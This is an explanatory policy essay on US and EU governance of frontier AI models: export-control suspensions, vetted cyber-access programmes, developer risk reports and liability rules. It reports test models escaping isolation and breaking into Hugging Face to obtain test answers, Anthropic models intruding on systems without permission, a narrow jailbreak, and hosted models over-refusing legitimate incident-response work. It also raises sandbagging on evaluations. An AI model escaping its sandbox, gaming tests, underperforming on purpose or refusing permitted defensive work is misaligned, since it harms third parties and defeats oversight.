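The early access is meant for defense. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both a system's owner and an attacker, so the owner benefits from having it first. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the possible recipients. It also created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding vulnerabilities and distributing repairs. A head start of a few weeks helps only those who install the repairs in that time, but it could matter a great deal to a hospital with a known flaw.

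Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This only prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, because section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already had under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

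The Congressional Research Service identified several ways the voluntary review could fail. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive model details in government systems would also give hackers a new target.

### The Fable and Mythos directive

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only for foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. SecureWorld described the letter as an order to disable both models for everyone.

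The restriction applied to only some users, but Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A provider that already knew its customers' nationalities might have kept serving Americans.

The government used export controls, which normally restrict sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. American law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not published the directive, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department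 had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the reasons therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making them look weak. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that somebody had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

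Anthropic distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would open up a wide range of hacking abilities. It said the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The company conceded that probably no developer could make a model immune to jailbreaks, and said it relied on monitoring to catch successful attacks. It argued that no frontier company could release anything if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

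The government still had a serious reason to be cautious. DW reported that American officials feared foreign militaries or intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could exploit software flaws that such models found. Anthropic had relied on its safeguards when it released Fable to the public, so evidence of a way around them bore directly on whether the release was safe. Officials could also lift a mistaken suspension, but nobody could take a working attack back from a hostile government. This reasoning supports a short pause while experts examine the evidence, but it doesn't explain why the company should have received only verbal evidence or what level of risk would have allowed the models to stay online.

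The government eased the restrictions in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a June 30 letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, but Mythos remained limited to government-approved American organisations, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

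Anthropic had made security commitments in return, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable returned with a new classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests and sometimes blocks harmless ones. In a post quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. For 18 days, Anthropic had needed a licence to serve foreign users. That requirement came less than a month after Trump signed an order whose framework was supposed to involve no licensing.

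The directive worked quickly because Anthropic was an American company and had kept the weights private. A similar directive could not have recalled GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released four days later.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company would then know the standard in advance and could contest the evidence. This process would take longer than sending a letter, so the statute would probably need to let officials suspend a model in an emergency and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

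### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a softer form of control. On June 26 it announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, but at first offered them to only about 20 companies. It had been showing the models to the government for the previous month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request, and described the first customers as trusted partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". News reports described a larger role for the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, wrote that the government had to clear the customers first. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) also reported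 that the government was approving customers case by case, and found no clear criteria for approval. OpenAI did not name the companies or say what kinds of organisation they were.

The request followed concerns from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. According to TechSpot, the administration wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models. Roytburg and Nolan reported that in OpenAI's own tests, Sol found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce one that worked, so it stayed below the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had spent 700,000 hours of processor time attacking its own system and planned two more weeks of testing by people.

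The administration lifted the limits by July 8. CAISI had run the tests, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI accepted the delay as a short-term step but said such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and people defending computer systems.

OpenAI presumably had the legal right to refuse, since nobody has reported an order compelling it to wait. But it was deciding two weeks after the Commerce Department had shut down models from a competitor, Anthropic, which was still waiting to restore Fable. A request made then carries an implied threat even if no official makes one. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the Anthropic suspension might affect companies' compliance with the voluntary framework. If a developer believes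 that refusing voluntary review will lead to a licence requirement, there is little difference between the two.

### The unpublished framework

OpenAI had expected written rules to replace this improvised arrangement. The administration said it finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that officials would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. White House staff went through the framework with technology companies on August 4. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies at the meeting. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said only participating companies would receive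 the details.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three unnamed people, that the framework would concentrate on the strongest American products and would not apply to open-weight models. If they are right, officials will review the models they could most easily withdraw later and skip those that nobody can withdraw. There are practical reasons for the exemption. Open models were still less capable than the best American ones, and a Chinese developer has little reason to volunteer for an American review. But an exemption based on how a developer distributes a model would also cover an American company that published the weights of a very capable one, and officials could act on that model only before its release.

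Customers who wanted early access also had difficulties. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership of the trusted-partner programme "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported widespread confusion about it. The executive order gives no criteria for choosing partners and does not describe how a company applies or what it can do if rejected.

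Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Gizmodo summarised in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

More than 25 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. They argued that a government owes the public an account of how it reviews such models, and that secrecy favours the companies that have seen the rules. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework and the legal authority behind it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News reported on it.

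The administration has not publicly defended the secrecy. The best available argument for it, suggested by The Next Web, is that adversaries would learn from a published framework what the government checks and what it misses. This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a hostile developer who had them could train a model to fail on purpose and so seem weaker than it is. The argument is much weaker for the rest of the framework. As The Next Web replied, an attacker learns little from knowing who conducts a review and how long it takes. The same is true of the rules for becoming a trusted partner.

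China publishes the pass marks for its assessments but not the questions that officials will ask. This shows that a government can publish a standard and keep the test private, although it hasn't made China's system fair or its political aims acceptable. In the United States, companies, courts, customers and other developers could not compare the evidence about Fable 5 with a public threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped a dangerous model or overreacted to a trivial demonstration.

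### Changes since September

On September 29, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the next agreement with Trump, a voluntary accord on supervising themselves through internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead and "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

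Trump then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that by mid-October it had begun working to a 120-day timetable and had told laboratories to report incidents in which their models misbehaved.

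In December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

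These commitments could produce better evidence than officials had in June, particularly if auditors can see unpublished test results. But they apply only to six companies, all of which the government could already identify and contact. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is a date for hiring the auditors but none for finishing the audits.

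## Hosted access for vetted customers

Whatever a government decides about a release, someone has to run the approved channel, and so far that has been the company that made the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the term that Kembery later used for this kind of control. Shevlane pointed out that a file of weights is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Publishing the file hands over both, but a developer who keeps it can let people use the model without giving them a copy.

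Shevlane doubted that developers could get the same result by publishing only part of a model. Microsoft researchers had tried this with the chatbot DialoGPT. They worried about its offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either couldn't generate any text or found substitute code online and had a fully working model.

His alternative combines two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use a model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction keep people from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users accessed through a web interface.

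### What a provider can do while it keeps the weights

| Power | What the provider does | Which risk this reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Check identity | Finds out who customers are before giving them access | Deliberate misuse |
| Limit uses | Blocks some requests, or allows them only from some customers | Deliberate misuse, and careless release if the provider keeps untested abilities closed |
| Monitor | Keeps records of requests and answers and screens them | Deliberate misuse, and flaws that nobody found before release |
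| Correct the model | Replaces the version that everyone uses | A model that nobody can recall or correct |
| Suspend access | Closes one account, or switches the model off | Deliberate misuse, and a model that nobody can recall or correct |

Hosting mostly limits how long the consequences of a careless release last, but none of these powers makes a company test a model properly before releasing it. Hosting also gives some protection against tampering, because customers who connect to the provider's own service don't download a model file that a criminal could have altered. A fake website can still use the provider's name, though.

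Anthropic's current models are a good example of how a developer can limit uses. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public gets Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organisations get Mythos. Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific work and Mythos scored 75.3%, so the safeguards reduced performance little on that test. Anthropic can offer different access to the public and to vetted organisations only because it controls the weights.

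### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

At first, Anthropic chose its customers itself. When it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations. They were to use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic said it restricted access because such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and defenders needed a head start.

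By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

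This brought Glasswing to about 200 organisations. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so Glasswing had reached roughly one in a thousand of them at best. That ratio somewhat understates the programme's benefit, because repairs to widely used software also protect people outside it. But Anthropic described checking, disclosing and fixing flaws as the new bottleneck, and it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

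In October Anthropic opened a broader route, the *Cyber Verification Program*, which takes applications from security professionals and has three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Applicants identify themselves and their organisation, describe their security work, and attest that they have the security controls for the tier they want. Successful applicants get Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocked requests. Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days and may later narrow or withdraw access.

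Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, and only on a paid plan. Glasswing's members are moving into Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews every new organisation with the US government. Approved organisations may use the models on their own code and systems. A security firm that wants to use them on a customer's systems must apply again for each service, and Anthropic is not yet approving products that customers operate themselves.

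### OpenAI's Daybreak

From early on, OpenAI aimed to give access to more users. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and by April was expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In June, OpenAI argued that the best defensive tools "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few".

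The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cybersecurity effort, and has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work, such as examining malware or responding to an incident. Daybreak Red is for customers who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and it includes models that OpenAI trained for this work.

The tiers differ enormously in how they handle advanced requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test made up of requests for tasks such as developing attacks and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0% of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. "Trusted access" can therefore describe two very different levels of capability, although Blue can still be useful because most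 of its customers don't need to write attacks.

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for a suitable plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key. Organisations describe their security work and the account they intend to use. Neither meeting the requirements nor signing a commercial contract guarantees approval. OpenAI forbids customers to resell access or build it into products for others, although it has a separate partner programme for that. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported partnerships with 16 large security vendors, whose customers can benefit without applying for access themselves. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months, prioritising defenders with few resources (Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*).

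But access has not widened evenly. Blue does not reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and individuals can't apply for Red. An independent researcher who passes every check therefore gets the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as any other customer. Anthropic, by contrast, includes Mythos 5.1 in its lowest tier.

### Privacy and exclusion

Customers who pass identity checks still give up some confidentiality. Someone investigating a security breach may want a model to read passwords, customer data and details of unpatched flaws. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and the Cyber Verification Program normally requires human review of anything its automated checks flag. OpenAI likewise does not give Daybreak customers zero data retention by default.

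Monitoring depends on the records, so neither company could do without them. Anthropic is working on a compromise in which automated checks would run on records stored in the customer's own cloud account. Some organisations that already have an exemption from retention can keep it until the compromise is ready.

Other people get no access at all. Anthropic considers whether a customer's legal environment creates a risk of compelled access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Both criteria are reasonable ways to keep a dangerous tool from being passed on, but a hospital's security team can't change the laws of its country. A volunteer who maintains free software under a pseudonym would have to give a company their real name. People without a paid plan are also excluded, though OpenAI's subsidies should help some of them.

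An identity check also establishes only who customers are, not what they intend. A verified customer can still misuse a model or collect its answers for distillation, and a thief can take over a verified account. Both companies have therefore tightened their sign-in rules and continue to monitor approved customers.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The main test of these arrangements came in July 2026, when an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole operation. It had entered through the systems that process datasets, collected credentials and spread across several groups of computers over a weekend. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts, but it did not know whose model had been used in the attack.

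Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could turn software flaws into attacks. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they found an unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with programming packages and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

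OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that screen customers' requests to measure the models' full abilities. In its August technical report, it concluded that its customer guardrails would have recognised the activity as unsafe. It also reported that in May AI agents had used the same package software in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and that in early July they had compromised it and caused an outage. OpenAI had therefore seen signs of weak isolation before the models reached Hugging Face.

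No check on customers could have prevented this, because OpenAI itself was using the models. A review before release might not have helped either, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the damage. The case fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that the law should cover what a large developer does internally as well as the models it sells.

OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype, reported the flaw to the software's maker, brought in outside investigators, and tightened controls on its research systems, which slowed its work somewhat. Knowing which company was involved clearly helped Hugging Face, which could work with OpenAI to reconstruct what had happened. But Hugging Face had not been able to identify OpenAI from the evidence on its own machines, and the public learned the name because OpenAI came forward.

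Anthropic has made comparable mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its models got into other people's systems without permission during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The company disclosed three of the incidents in July. Its initial search of about 141,000 records had missed the fourth, which dated from January. A larger search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

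#### The refusals

Hugging Face's staff then wanted to investigate the attack by having AI models read a log of more than 17,000 events, work out the order in which things happened and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

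The team switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Neither the attackers' data nor the credentials mentioned in it left the company's systems.

In this case, OpenAI's closed models had carried out the attack and an open-weight model that nobody could withdraw helped the victim, whereas this debate usually treats open-weight models as the attacker's tool. This is only one case, and Hugging Face had some interest in telling the story this way because its business depends on open models. Even so, the company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

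OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the obstacle was the limits on what providers could verify, rather than the models' capabilities. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, wants customers to be able to send proof of who they are and where their data came from, so that a provider could make a narrow exception. This is plausible, but OpenMined is promoting its own approach, and a provider would still have to decide whose proof to accept during an emergency.

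Providers have responded by vetting more defenders in advance. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the intrusion. In August it acknowledged that its safeguards could block legitimate defensive work and said that Blue access would remove the safeguards that sit outside the model and screen requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders, not only Hugging Face, were meeting high refusal rates from the leading models.

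Advance approval would probably have solved Hugging Face's immediate problem, since incident response is one of Blue's purposes. Approval would be much less useful to a company that applied after discovering an attack, because Anthropic's target of seven business days, though quick for a background check, is too slow for an intrusion that spreads over a weekend.

Approved customers also depend on the channel. When the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, even customers who had followed the rules lost both models overnight. An open-weight model on a company's own computers is a sensible backup, but GLM-5.2 needs expensive hardware that Hugging Face had and many small organisations lack.

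### Whether the providers deserve trust

A trusted provider may still be careless, and outsiders have to judge how careful it is largely from evidence the provider selects.

In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report for security specialists, notes that the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its assessment of known chemical and biological dangers as a result. A developer's power to limit how customers use a model does little to reduce risk while the software that enforces the limits has such a gap.

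METR, an independent group that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) broadly agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' still limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence and were not sure Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples omitted from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

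This agreement is less reassuring than it first appears. If the risk is low because models have limited abilities, it may rise with each better model, and Anthropic has released several since July. Strong safeguards would have been a more lasting reason for low risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

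*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a reply that month from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to the critic Nathan Calvin. Amodei defended the company's wider record by pointing to choices that had cost it money, such as delaying Mythos and imposing strict biological safeguards. Calvin had complained, among other things, about a letter to Congress that blamed the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests on the configuration error rather than on the models' aims. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. Choices that cost a company money are some evidence of good faith, but they don't show whether a particular safeguard works.

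Anthropic has since given METR closer access, showing it a private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data for a review published on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

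The public can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's broader findings on that subject. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a fair reason for a company worried about proliferation. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it rather than Anthropic's.

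## Liability and penalties for a named developer

Even when outsiders can't check how careful a developer is, they can try to make carelessness expensive. An identifiable developer may lose lawsuits, pay fines, lose customers and face higher insurance premiums. These costs give it a financial incentive to prevent harm, but the incentive is sometimes weak.

### When a precaution pays

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to pay for a precaution, such as extra testing before a release, and cares only about money. It will take the precaution if

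p × min(H, A) × Δq > the cost of the precaution

Here p is the chance that, if harm occurs, the victims identify the developer and make it pay. H is the harm in dollars and A is the developer's assets. The formula uses the smaller of H and A because victims can't collect more than the developer has. Δq is how much the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

Say the harm would be $1 billion, and a precaution costing $5 million would cut its probability from 1% to 0.2%. The precaution prevents $8 million in expected harm, which is 0.8% of $1 billion, so it is worth taking from society's point of view. The developer's own saving depends on its circumstances:

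| Developer | p | Most it could pay | Expected saving | Takes the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named, with ample assets | 1 | $1 billion | $8 million | Yes |
| Anonymous, with ample assets | 0.1 | $1 billion | $0.8 million | No |
| Named, with $50 million | 1 | $50 million | $0.4 million | No |

The named developer with $50 million has even less reason to be careful than the anonymous one, although a court could easily find it. Naming a developer raises p, the probability that it faces a claim, but does not change A, the amount it has to lose. In this example, a rich developer takes the precaution only if p is above 0.625, and a developer certain to face a claim takes the precaution only if A is more than $625 million.

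Customers can add to the pressure on a named developer. A company with a valuable brand may lose years of sales after an accident, whereas someone like Audnai can switch usernames. But customers mainly punish harm to themselves. They have less reason to leave a provider whose model has damaged somebody else's computers, and they can't react to an accident they never hear about.

### Developers who can't pay

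The developer with $50 million is judgment-proof, the legal term for someone unable to pay the damages a court might award. In AI, the term can usefully include developers who are too hard for courts to reach. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models accidents in which the people responsible have too little money to pay for the harm they might cause. They take too little care because they can lose no more than they own, however large the harm. They also have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily, since much of the cover would benefit other people.

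Character.AI, a service on which people chat with artificial characters, shows how limited a well-known developer's assets can be. Earlier in 2026 it settled several lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, though the lawsuits didn't necessarily cause this.

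*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), released in December, reports that the winning bidder for the company's app, brand and models offered over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney bid another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court must still approve both sales, and the hearing is due on December 7 and 8.

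The two bids total about $52 million, close to the assets of the poor developer in the example, and anyone with a claim for damages would have to share the proceeds with other creditors. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026). For victims, A is the assets the developer has left when they collect, which may be far less than it had when it released the model.

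A legal name can also reveal little. The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when Character.AI selected it to open the bidding for the app. Character.AI tried to keep the people behind it secret. The judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company disclose them, and it named the investment firm Octave Advisors, as Harrison Dupré reported.

Some precautions make an accident smaller instead of less likely. A developer might limit the damage from an attack to $500 million by detecting it early. A developer with only $50 million gains nothing from this, because the attack would bankrupt it either way. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, studied this kind of accident and found that the best policy could be to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity altogether. This conclusion is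 much harsher than Shavell's, and it matters for AI because monitoring and emergency shutdowns are largely meant to limit damage.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require developers to buy insurance. In the example, compulsory cover of $625 million would restore the incentive. An insurer that charged exactly its expected payout would charge $6.25 million to a developer that skipped the precaution and $1.25 million to one that took it. The $5 million saving would be just enough to pay for the precaution.

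This works only if the insurer can tell the two developers apart. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how much care their customers take, and to weaken them when insurers can't. If the insurer charged everyone the same premium, the developer with $50 million would save nothing by taking the precaution. It would also lose its original $0.4 million incentive, because the insurer would pay for the accident.

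Insurers will find it difficult to judge how careful an AI developer is, as METR did with Anthropic. Unlike METR, an insurer can refuse to sell cover until the developer shows it the evidence. But insurers have few past accidents from which to estimate the probability of a claim, and a flaw in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

In October 2020 the European Parliament recommended compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compensation for deaths and injuries capped at €2 million for a single operation of a system. That cap might be enough for an accident involving a delivery robot, but it is far too low for the accident in the example. The liability bill the European Commission proposed in 2022 did not include compulsory insurance.

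Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that the insurance a developer must carry should depend on its model's dangerous capabilities. He also wanted courts to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. These damages would make developers pay something for the risk of a disaster too large to insure. Insurance on the scale of the example exists in the nuclear industry, where American operators have had to carry $500 million of private cover per site since 2024.

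A simpler rule would let only developers with enough assets release strong models. Shavell warned that such a rule could exclude people whose work would do more good than harm. In an earlier version of the paper, *Minimum Asset Requirements And Compulsory Liability Insurances* (2002), he also wrote that such requirements are desirable only if the victims are not the firm's own customers. This is plausibly because customers who understand a risk will pay less for the product, so the firm already bears part of the cost. The case for asset requirements is therefore stronger for a model that helps criminals attack strangers than for a chatbot that gives its own users bad tax advice.

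None of these rules can make up for a low p. Even with unlimited insurance, the anonymous developer in the example saves only $0.8 million, and Audnai is unlikely to buy a policy under a real name.

### The European Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, will make it easier for injured people to claim from the makers of software. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to its preamble (reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

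The directive also gives the injured person other businesses to pursue if the manufacturer is out of reach:

1. The manufacturer is liable, whether it developed the product or only put its own name on it. It also answers for defective components that it integrated into the product.
2. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, its importer and its authorised representative are liable too.
3. If it has no importer or representative in the Union, a company that handles its deliveries is liable.
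4. If the claimant can't identify any of these in the Union, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

A family harmed by a European app built on a Chinese model could therefore sue the app's maker. The app maker would have good reason to find out who developed the model and whether that developer could reimburse it. This sequence also makes the representatives that foreign providers must appoint under the AI Act more important, because they could become liable for damage themselves. But the AI Act exempts many open-weight models from that requirement, and a representative may have few assets.

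Someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially becomes a manufacturer. Unless product-safety rules set another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. This test identifies danger better than the Commission's one-third computing threshold, because removing a model's refusals could count as a substantial modification however little computation it took.

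However, to avoid discouraging research and innovation, the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away an altered model would probably be exempt. A company that publishes weights for free while selling hosted access to the same model is less likely to be, because the directive treats free supply as commercial if it is part of a business. Courts will also have to decide whether a model counts as open source when its developer has kept the training code and data private.

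The directive lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it to recover the cost of the July intrusion. It also wouldn't cover much of the damage from a large cyberattack on businesses.

A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence could be important for AI, because developers are sometimes surprised by what their models can do.

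If the liable company is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without using tax revenue. This would help victims but would not make a judgment-proof developer more careful.

The directive will take effect unevenly because each country has to write it into its own law. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

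### Fines in California and New York

A developer owes damages only after an accident, but a state can fine it for breaking a safety rule even if nobody gets hurt. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. Violations include failing to report a serious incident and failing to follow the developer's own published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

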